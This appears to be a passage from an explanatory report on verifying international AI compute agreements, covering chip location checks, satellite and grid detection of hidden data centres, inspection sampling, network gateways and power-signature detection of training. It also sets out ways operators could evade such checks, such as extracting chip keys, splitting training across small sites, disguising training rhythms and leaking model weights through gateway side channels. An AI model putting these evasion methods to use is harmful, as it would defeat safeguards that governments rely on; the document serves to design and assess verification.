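A register would be easier to keep accurate if its keeper could check the chips' locations remotely. One method works because no signal travels faster than light. Each chip holds a secret key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows at most 100 km between the chip and the server.

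Suppose a server in Singapore sends a question to a chip that should be just across the border in Malaysia. If the answer arrives after 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 km. Southern China is about 2,000 km away, so an answer from there would take at least 20 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer to make a chip seem further away than it is, but cannot make it seem closer. Forwarding the question to China through a computer in Malaysia does not help, because the signal still has to travel to China and back.

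The method has several weaknesses:

- Ordinary networks take detours and add delays. An answer after 25 milliseconds could come from China or from a nearby chip with a slow connection, so trusted servers need to be close to the data centres they check.
- The test locates the key. Someone who extracts it from the chip can leave a small device in Malaysia to answer, and ship the chip elsewhere.
- A chip that does not answer could be in a secret data centre, but it could also be broken or switched off.
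- Many existing chips would need new software, and their owners could refuse to install it.

Scher and colleagues think software-based tracking is useful mainly against companies and individuals, because current chips probably could not withstand an attack by a state. They cite an estimate that sufficiently secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and they hope that adding them to existing chips would take another one or two.

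The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. It could choose location signals, site inspections or statements by companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, that the company could implement the rules (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)), but he had nothing from them in writing.

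The inspection option is weaker than it sounds. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text specifies "periodic" rather than random audits, which gives owners time to prepare. The alleged use of replica servers suggests this danger is real.

The bill's chances improved after the Megaspeed affair. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The text that House Republicans released on 8 December included language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). The text would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, a former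 White House official told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House had not yet voted on the defence bill.

If passed, the March version of the act would cover only chips outside the United States. It could help American officials follow exports, but China would learn nothing from it about the chips in American data centres. A treaty would need the same checks on both sides, with trusted servers that neither government could secretly control.

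## Finding undeclared computing sites

An unregistered chip will not respond to queries from a trusted server, so inspectors have to find the building that houses it. The difficulty depends mostly on the size of the site. A site with tens of thousands of AI chips is easier to find because it uses as much electricity as a town and turns nearly all of it into heat, while a site with 16 chips could fit in a storeroom.

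### Large sites

AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands beside the data centre or on its roof. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, this is a key reason outsiders can find large data centres.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group's analysts identify data centres in satellite images by looking for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup diesel generators along the walls, and a substation connecting the site to the grid. A building of similar size with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

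The cooling units also show roughly how much computing a site does. Analysts count the units and measure the fans, then use a model based on hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat the units can remove. From that, they estimate how much power the computers use and then the number of chips. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, the model estimated about 210 megawatts (MW) of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Its estimates for other sites were between 77 and 118 per cent of figures from other sources. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of those cases, so errors at a new site could be larger. When its analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

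The last step, inferring chips from power, is the weakest. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, assuming that the site uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. The same power would run about 117,000 actual H100s, so better chips could increase the site's compute by more than 40 per cent without any change visible to satellites.

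Satellite images sometimes show whether a building is in use. In an image from August 2026, the fans on some of Horinger's cooling towers appeared as coloured smears, a sign that they were spinning, and Epoch AI concluded that the building was operating. Thermal cameras on drones can also help show whether a building is in use, but the host state can bar drones from its airspace.

Construction is easier to follow than operation, because it changes a wide area of land over many months. Free images with a resolution of ten metres can show that a site has been cleared. FAS compared images of the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Khazna reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was still going up in August. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's xAI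 had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and an image from October showed 12.

Inspectors could test a state's declarations in the same way. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of computers a building will hold. In the United States, public permits add detail, such as the number and power of the backup generators, but a government hiding a site would be unlikely to publish its permits.

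In all these cases the analysts already knew where to look. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, and Epoch AI usually starts from a news report, a company announcement or an existing database. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's analysts searched images of the county, found newly cleared land, and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site they knew in Indiana.

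By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. Some of the rest may be missing only because the group concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. But some large sites lack the usual outward signs of a data centre. Amazon's standard design, for example, has no obvious fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

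### How the signs fade as sites shrink

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, traced what happens to each sign as a site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Cooling, seen from above | Electricity use | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10,000** | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual on a building of about 2,000 square metres | About 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, as well as smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
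| **1,000** | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | About 1 MW | Thousands of data centres, as well as supermarkets and cold stores |
| **100** | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the whole site fits in a 12-metre container | About 0.1 MW | Millions of medium-sized businesses in the United States alone |

The biggest change comes between the first two rows. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore suspicious, while an air-cooled chiller is not. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but that is little help if the outside of the building looks ordinary.

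Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10 MW. The 10 MW figure is based on a single analysis, in which a program for classifying satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for where the threshold lies. Intelligence agencies may have better images and methods, but a state trying to hide a site would make it harder to find than those in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

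If the detection limit is roughly right, satellites could help a lot in enforcing a high cap on training compute, but very little in enforcing a low one. A single site with 10,000 H100s would need four to eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in MIRI's draft treaty in two to four weeks.

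Sales records offer a separate way to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures that trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster could be no larger than that, but this limit is still far too high to be reassuring.

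Koopmanschap and Barten examine three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring declared chips, and searching for hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as thresholds fall. The other two tasks concern chips that inspectors already know about.

### Data centres under the sea

A state might also try to put a large site where satellites cannot photograph it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed could complete a frontier training run.

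Underwater data centres already exist, but they are small. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. They drew 240 kilowatts (kW). The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial capsules off Hainan and a partly submerged site near Shanghai that was using 2.3 MW in May 2026. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need 150 to 200 MW.

Power and cooling are manageable underwater, since undersea cables already carry far more than 200 MW and seawater is an excellent coolant. The main obstacle is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half an hour. Technicians fix many such faults by hand, such as by unplugging a connector or cleaning dust off an optical fibre. Microsoft's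 underwater servers failed only about an eighth as often as similar ones on land, perhaps because their capsule contained dry nitrogen and no people. But nobody could repair those that did fail, and a different atmosphere would not prevent faults in the optical connections. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could manage with large amounts of spare equipment, at great cost and with long delays, which would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency.

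They then considered how inspectors might detect such a site:

- **Heat.** In a calm lake or inlet, the waste heat might warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C. In most open coastal waters it would spread out too much to stand out from natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 °C. Thermal satellites can follow the warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant is about 30 times as powerful and releases its water at the surface.
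- **Sound.** Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km to pick this up, which usually means inside the host's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make the same hum, so inspectors would need sonar to confirm what they had heard.
- **Construction.** Only about 60 ships in the world lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the necessary power cables. These ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has switched off its transmitter. Few shipyards can build the pressure vessels.

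Monitors would have by far their best chance of detecting an undeclared site at sea while it was being built, but they would miss that chance if the work was finished before monitoring began. Repairs could later reveal the site, because ships would have to keep returning to it. If an agreement allowed it, each side could also place microphones or send underwater survey vehicles along the other's coast.

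Teague and colleagues think an underwater site is less likely than one underground or in an ordinary industrial building. Sites on land are easier to maintain and attract less attention during construction, though once running they may be easier to find than a site on the seabed. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from compressors and fans even in an underground site, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the sensors must be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country.

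### Many small sites instead of one

The methods described so far work best when many chips are in one place. Ordinary training requires this because the chips combine their corrections and update a shared model after every batch of data, so they need extremely fast links. In distributed training, each of several sites trains its own copy of the model for a while on its own share of the data. The sites then exchange and merge their updates and continue training. Because they communicate much less often, they can be far apart.

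Spreading training across many small sites makes it harder to detect by satellite because no single site needs unusual cooling or a large grid connection. Inspectors would have to pick out many ordinary-looking buildings. Modelling published in 2026 found that networks of small unregistered clusters could exceed the training thresholds in proposed agreements, at extra cost.

The MIRI draft's register counts chips that work on the same job as one cluster, so it covers such networks. But inspectors who found 16 or fewer chips in one building could not easily show that the chips belonged to a larger network, and the owner could deny it.

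MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that, in addition to the 16-H100 limit on computing power, owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips. Sixteen H100s have this much memory, but other chips can have more for the same computing power. Each site in a distributed run has to hold a complete copy of the model, so sites with less memory must train a smaller model, which needs more training to reach the same level of ability.

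MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model on unregistered clusters and require five times as many sites. Each additional site needs equipment, money and technicians, any of whom might talk. These figures come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

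The new trigger would also cover some harmless clusters. Running a large open-weight model takes a lot of memory but relatively little computing power, so some businesses and universities would have to register even though they don't train models.

### What the electricity grid reveals

Even a small site needs an unusual amount of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examined whether that would be enough to find one in the United States. An H100 draws about 1 kW, including its share of the server, so a site with 16 of them draws 16 kW before cooling. Cooling adds about 60 per cent, bringing the total to roughly 26 kW, as much as some 20 average American households at 1.2 kW each. On the same assumptions, 20,000 H100s draw about 32 MW, as much as 26,000 homes.

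The largest undeclared computing sites could be hidden in few places, because only about fifty industrial sites in the country use so much power that another 32 MW might go unnoticed. They are refineries, steel mills, chemical works and similar plants, all in industries that governments and analysts already document closely.

At the lower end, Parshall rules out homes, because a 16-chip site would use at least half the capacity of the transformer that serves a typical group of houses and would need strong cooling all year. Businesses are harder to rule out by average power use alone, because about 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, or about one in six, average more than 25 kW.

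The daily pattern of electricity use narrows the search much further. Engineers describe this pattern with the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. An office that averages 26 kW but reaches 52 kW in the afternoon has a load factor of 0.5, which is typical of a business. A training site runs day and night, so its load factor is close to 1. Among 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a model of the whole American building stock, almost none did. A chip site with its own meter should therefore stand out, and switching it off at night to hide it would sacrifice much of its output.

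Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful. They conclude that a 100 kW load has no distinctive power signature, because many refrigerated stores and telephone exchanges also run around the clock. Parshall's data suggest that really flat consumption is much rarer than they imply. But most of the measured buildings were on campuses, and the national figure comes from a model. The analysis also omits metered installations other than buildings, such as some pumping stations.

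Utilities already search for hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that there were up to about 4,000 sites, each using 20 to 40 kW, similar to a 16-chip cluster. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, installed smart meters and later compared the power entering each local line with the total recorded by customers' meters. Any gap beyond normal losses pointed to theft. The smart-meter programme as a whole cut theft by more than 80 per cent.

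The comparison is encouraging but limited. Most of the improvement came before the line-by-line checks were in place, and those checks find only electricity that nobody pays for, so they would miss a secret computing site that paid its bills. Utilities also had a financial reason to look for thieves, but they would have little reason to look for a paying customer unless a regulator ordered them to.

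Such searches also intrude on privacy. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who averaged more than about 3.8 kW, a seventh of what a 16-chip site uses, and now faces a lawsuit. Searching only business customers would reduce the problem, since American law protects homes more strongly than businesses.

More frequent measurements might reveal training itself. The chips in a cluster speed up and slow down together, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, about every ten seconds in one job Parshall examined. In tests that added recorded jobs to real grid data, this rhythm was often clear on a building's own meter but much harder to find further up the line. False alarms are the greater problem, because one a day on each of the 200,000 local lines in the United States would produce about six million a month. For now, the method could help confirm a suspicion about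 one building, but not search a country. Kimpson and colleagues have tested a similar method on meters at declared data centres.

### How many places inspectors would have to visit

A small computing site is harder to detect when it shares a meter with a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power that a 16-chip cluster would go unnoticed in their total use. Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of these sites.

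Suppose that N places could contain a hidden site, that k of them do, and that inspectors visit n. Each hidden site escapes with a probability of 1 − n/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, this must be 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/k))

If 100 hidden sites are among 100,000 candidates, inspectors need to visit about 2,950 candidates, or 2.95 per cent, because 0.05^(1/100) is about 0.9705. This is the same calculation that gave 527 cans in the plutonium store. If there were 1,000 hidden sites, 300 visits would be enough. If there were only ten, inspectors would need about 25,900. Splitting a project among more sites makes each one harder to notice, but it also reduces the number of visits inspectors need to find at least one.

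Parshall applies this formula to secret training runs of different sizes. The table gives the number of visits a year for each size when the aim is to find at least one site within two years.

| Secret training run | Sites have 16 chips, every visit succeeds | Sites have 16 chips, half the visits miss | Size of sites unknown, every visit succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10^25 FLOP** | 24,100 | 48,200 | 40,000 |
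| **10^26 FLOP** | 2,650 | 5,300 | 6,750 |
| **10^27 FLOP** | 270 | 530 | 800 |

For comparison, the US workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. Detecting either of the two larger runs would take far fewer, even if half the visits to the right building failed. Detecting the smallest would take more in two of the three cases. The memory limit also reduces the number of visits needed, because organisers of a 10^26 FLOP run who kept to it would need more than twice as many 16-chip sites. About 1,200 visits a year would then be enough.

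These numbers apply only if electricity records have already revealed every site that uses a large part of its host's electricity. Parshall tested a very simple check that flagged any meter whose monthly total rose by a fifth and stayed up for six months. It missed 17 to 26 per cent of the sites it should have caught. Adding the missed sites to the pool roughly doubles the number of random visits needed, although better checks would probably miss fewer.

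Two years is also longer than the response windows in Gan's model, which started at 12 months and then shrank. To find the same sites within one year, inspectors would need to double their annual visits. For the 10^26 FLOP run, that would still be only about 5,300 visits a year if every visit succeeded.

A lower limit is much harder to enforce. Parshall's smallest run is ten times the maximum in the MIRI draft. A run just above that maximum would need so few sites that random visits would be impractical. With only five to find, inspectors would have to visit 45 per cent of all candidates under the formula. They would have to rely on sales records or informants to narrow the search. Finding one small cluster would give them a reason to examine its connections and records, and perhaps to demand access to other sites, but it would not prove that a large run existed.

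All of these estimates use American data, and no comparable study covers China. They also do not apply to off-grid sites that generate their own electricity. Most importantly, Parshall assumes that whoever does the search can trust the meters. A government looking for lawbreakers on its own territory usually can, but a foreign inspector would be relying on records from the suspected state unless the agreement let inspectors install their own meters on the grid.

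China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows that even a government searching its own territory may struggle to find computing sites. In 2021 the authorities closed mines and ordered officials to look for abnormal electricity use. University of Cambridge data put China's share of the world's Bitcoin mining at almost nothing that August, but at 22.3 per cent in September. The national order to search electricity records was published only in late September, so these figures are weak evidence of how well such searches work. But miners had evidently kept a large, electricity-intensive industry running through the earlier closures.

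## Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they still have to check whether its chips are doing only what the operator declared, without seeing the operator's code, data or model weights.

Many AI companies already scan their customers' requests for prohibited uses. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), adding AI research to those uses would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be hard.

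### Evidence from inside the chip

Several of the proposed checks use hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. A tiny change to a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. An operator can therefore give inspectors the hash of a record today and keep the record private. If the inspectors later ask for the record, the operator cannot swap it for another without changing the hash.

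*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes how some processors already use hashes to prove what software they are running. The chip signs a random number with its secret key, as in the location check, and anyone can check the signature using the manufacturer's certificate. The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the basic firmware to the application, and includes the hashes in the signed report. The signature proves that the report comes from a genuine chip, and the hashes prove that the software is the version both sides approved.

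Nvidia offers such features under the name Confidential Computing. Baker and colleagues, whose RAND paper supplied the four goals of inspection, suggest that chips could also log traces of their activity for confidential analysis. They think this approach could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any other.

Checking what declared chips are doing currently depends on trusting their manufacturer. American inspectors at a Chinese site would rely on certificates from Huawei, and Chinese inspectors at an American site would rely on certificates from Nvidia. *OVIG* (2026) reports that recent research has also found that AI work on protected chips can still be exposed to attacks through the chip's internal design or the computer around it. Even a genuine report from a chip may reveal little, because a general-purpose training program has the same hash whether it is training a permitted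 model or a forbidden one. The operator would therefore have to commit to the data and settings as well.

Many existing chips would need to be replaced or fitted with an extra device. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. They estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the wider framework as at an early design stage.

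### Taps on the network

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable, so inspectors can use it without trusting the chips at either end. Baker and colleagues propose taps on the links between AI chips, where inspectors could compare the traffic with the declared work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a version for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world:

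1. All traffic in and out passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message, other than its content, where the operator could hide extra information. Where this takes random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result.
3. The gateway hashes the content and sends the inspectors only the hashes. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the operator a copy, so it can confirm that nothing else has gone to them.
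4. The operator stores the original data.
5. Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the work and reports whether the results agree.

Each side can watch the output of any processor it does not trust. This is an advantage over chip features, because a survey cited by Cankaya and colleagues found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

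Inspectors can check a random sample of records, as nuclear inspectors do with cans of plutonium. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the total traffic. If one in 100,000 is false, the same number of checks gives only a 3 per cent chance, and inspectors would need about 300,000 checks to reach 95 per cent. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch large-scale misreporting, but it can easily miss a few important false records.

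Nobody has yet built the gateway. Its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A working gateway would make it hard to get the results of secret computing out of the data centre unnoticed, but it would not stop the computing itself.

Some information could still leak through the answers that the site's models send to customers. Tiny rounding differences can keep a repeated calculation from exactly matching the original, so inspectors have to tolerate small discrepancies, which a dishonest operator could exploit. For a site with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, Cankaya and colleagues estimate a worst-case leak of about 40 megabits a second. At that rate, an operator could send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Software that makes AI calculations exactly repeatable would shrink the leak, and the Chinese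 company DeepSeek has released such software with its V4 model.

The gateway is also useless if data can leave by another route. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) concludes that inspectors could probably limit secret communication from the rest of the building to a few kilobits a second, using enclosures, sensors, jamming and surprise inspections, for less than 1 per cent of the cost of the computers. At five kilobits a second, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak. They would take about four hours through a 40-megabit-a-second leak in the gateway, so the gateway is the more urgent problem. The estimate for the rest of the building comes from three weeks of desk research and needs testing by people skilled at defeating security measures.

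### Repeating a sample of the work

The last step of the gateway procedure, repeating some of the work, can also be used on its own. For training, *OVIG* describes an approach called proof-of-learning, in which the developer records which data it used at each stage and regularly saves the model's weights. An inspector picks two consecutive saves, starts from the earlier one, trains on the recorded data, and checks that the result matches the later one.

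Suppose a developer has divided a run into 10,000 such stages and faked 1 per cent of them. Repeating 300 stages chosen at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake and uses 3 per cent of the original compute. For the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run in the earlier example, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat those stages in under three days.

Inspectors can check inference in a similar way. In the method from *DiFR* (2025), the operator declares the model, its settings and the starting value for its random choices. The inspector's computer runs the declared model on a sample of requests and answers, and scores how closely each token in the answers matches the model's output. A poor overall match suggests that the operator used another model or other settings. Because the test is statistical, harmless rounding differences need not raise an alarm.

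Repetition has two weaknesses besides the need for a computer that both sides trust. A dishonest developer might prepare fake code and data that pass a partial check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes as an unsolved problem. The check also comes after the run. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish audits of declared runs from checks on chip activity, which can catch a forbidden run while it is still going. An audit at the end of the year is too late if a leader has only a few months to respond to a breakout.

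In principle, a cryptographic proof could replace the repetition. The operator would attach to each result a proof that it had done the calculation correctly, without revealing the inputs. *OVIG* regards such proofs as attractive but says they still require too much computation for routine use on large training runs. There are also doubts about what they prove. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a finding that a "hollow" model can, with little computation, pass a proof meant for a real one.

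### Making the accounts add up

To check that an operator's list of jobs is complete, inspectors can use compute accounting, in which the declared work has to add up to what the hardware could have done. Repeating the listed jobs cannot show that none are missing.

In a 30-day month, 10,000 H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours. Suppose the operator declares jobs that used 5 million and attributes another 0.7 million to repairs. The remaining 1.5 million are unexplained. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP run needs about 2.2 million chip-hours, so it would not fit into one month's unexplained hours but would fit into two months' worth. A run at the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP, needs about 350,000, so four of them would fit into a single month's unexplained hours.

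The operator may reply that the chips were idle because it had too few customers, which is plausible. The operator may also have overstated how long the declared jobs took. If a job actually ran at 50 per cent of the chips' peak speed but the operator reported 40 per cent, a fifth of the declared time was free for something else. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently each job could have run and have an independent measure of how hard the chips were working.

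Every operation uses energy, so a power meter looks like the obvious measure. Kimpson and colleagues tested how much it could prove, using Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. The energy a chip uses over a period is

total energy = declared operations × their energy cost + hidden operations × their energy cost + overhead

An electricity meter measures only total energy use. The energy used per operation varied about 25-fold with the format and values of the numbers, and by a factor of two even within a single format. The same meter reading can therefore correspond to very different numbers of operations.

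Kimpson and colleagues report the largest amount of hidden work the meter could not rule out, as a share of the most work the chip could have done in the declared number format.

| What the inspectors know | Hidden work they cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| **Total energy, and the number format of the declared work** | 1.16 |
| **Also the energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it** | 0.34 |
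| **Also that any hidden work resembles the AI calculations in the experiments** | 0.071 |
| **Also that the chip was in use throughout, which narrows its overhead** | 0.059 |

The figure in the top row is a theoretical ceiling, and it is above 1 because chips work faster in some formats than in others. In a test, the researchers hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than honest work could have used. By either figure, a power meter alone is a poor check on how much work a chip does.

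The lower rows look much better, but they depend on conditions that inspectors cannot yet meet. Repeating the work helps only if inspectors know how fast the operator's chip was running, and they have no usable way to measure that independently. Without that measurement, the figure stays at about 1. Even at 0.059, the gap would allow about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP a month across 10,000 H100s, more than MIRI's draft permits for a whole training run, though nobody has tested whether the figure holds at that scale.

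### Recognising training by its power use

A power meter can still help inspectors tell what kind of work the chips are doing. During training, chips calculate at the same time and then wait while they exchange results, typically about once a second in large runs. This creates a rhythm in power use that is often clear on the building's own meter. Inference has no such steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

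Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the power supply of a building or rack could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated one. One large job took 90 per cent of the peak power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The large job was the declared inference in half the simulations and hidden training in the other half.

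The rhythm of a real training run drifts as chips overheat or links get congested, so the researchers borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. A program cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures how strong each frequency is in each piece, and looks for a strong frequency that changes only slowly from one piece to the next. It raises an alarm if the best match scores higher than 99 per cent of recordings of honest use.

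When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the program caught at least 96 per cent of them from five minutes of data. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent when the rhythm was steady, but only 23 per cent when it drifted moderately. The meter only has to take two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

The researchers tried eight ways of disguising the training, most of them at several strengths. In 43 of 46 combinations, the program still caught at least 95 per cent of runs. The strongest disguise escaped detection in 73 per cent of the five-minute recordings, but training runs last much longer than that, which gives the program more evidence. After a day it had caught 87 per cent of the runs using this disguise, with a false alarm for about one honest site in a thousand. Nearly all of the remaining runs would have escaped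 even with longer monitoring.

That disguise made the training less effective, so the operator needed 93 per cent more compute to reach the same result, even though the chips ran as fast as before. On 10,000 H100s, the example run would take almost 18 days instead of nine. The extra chip-hours would also make the run harder to hide from compute accounting. However, the 93 per cent figure comes from training a very small model on one chip, and nobody knows whether it holds for frontier models.

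An alarm shows that power use has a training-like rhythm, but permitted work can also produce this rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents with a finished model or running small training jobs that an agreement allows. Equipment that smooths a site's power use for the grid could weaken the signal, so the meter has to be between that equipment and the chips. The method still needs a test in a real data centre, which the researchers say they are planning.

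### Sensors closer to the chip

Three other experiments from 2026 used real chips and measured them from much closer. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia chips, which report things like power, temperature and memory use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around a chip's power cables. Both teams gave a program labelled examples of training, inference and other work so that it could learn to tell them apart. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used a probe, but gave the program examples of only the declared work and had it flag anything that looked different.

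| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chips tested** | Nine types | One H200 | One H200 |
| **Readings per second** | 1 | 10 million | 200,000 |
| **Main result** | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy on models it had not met | At least 99.9% of training flagged |
| **Training caught under the hardest disguises** | 43–87% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Did not test the one that worked best elsewhere |

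Built-in sensors cost nothing and already exist in large numbers. But their readings pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the chip can prevent tampering. Inspectors would then have to trust the manufacturer again. Their program also wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of honest work. At a site with 10,000 chips, that could mean 300 false alarms at any moment.

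An outside probe does not rely on the operator's software, but someone has to install and guard it. The four disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests had a drawback here too, typically slowing training by 28 to 69 per cent compared with ordinary training of the same model.

Kimpson's approach doesn't require inspectors to predict how an operator might cheat. In a test that mixed short bursts of training into declared inference, the monitor caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. Its accuracy depends on the reference recordings from which it learns what honest work looks like. When the recordings left out a permitted activity, the monitor stayed in alarm almost the whole time that activity was running. Those false alarms are a nuisance but easy to notice, whereas recordings that contained some training could cause the monitor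 to miss hidden training later without any sign of a problem.

Inspectors therefore have to be present while the operator makes the recordings, and should repeat them over several days, because a reference from a single session flagged 29 per cent of honest work from other days. They should also occasionally run some known training to check that the alarm still works. Nuclear disarmament specialists face much the same difficulty when they compare warheads with a reference warhead, because they first have to establish that the reference is real.

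An alarm from Kimpson's monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared. Like an anomaly in nuclear accounts, it is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. The experiment used only one small model. A commercial site may serve dozens of large ones and would need a recording for each kind of work.

All these detectors are designed to tell training from inference, on the assumption that this is the distinction worth policing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that it may stop being a reliable boundary as models gain more of their ability from extra computing during use. A training detector also would not help enforce Amodei's proposed wait before a new model is used to help build the next one.

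### Slowing the links between chips

An agreement could make training impractical, rather than detect it, by limiting how fast data can move between groups of chips. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would need physical access to install and watch the equipment, but would not have to see any code.

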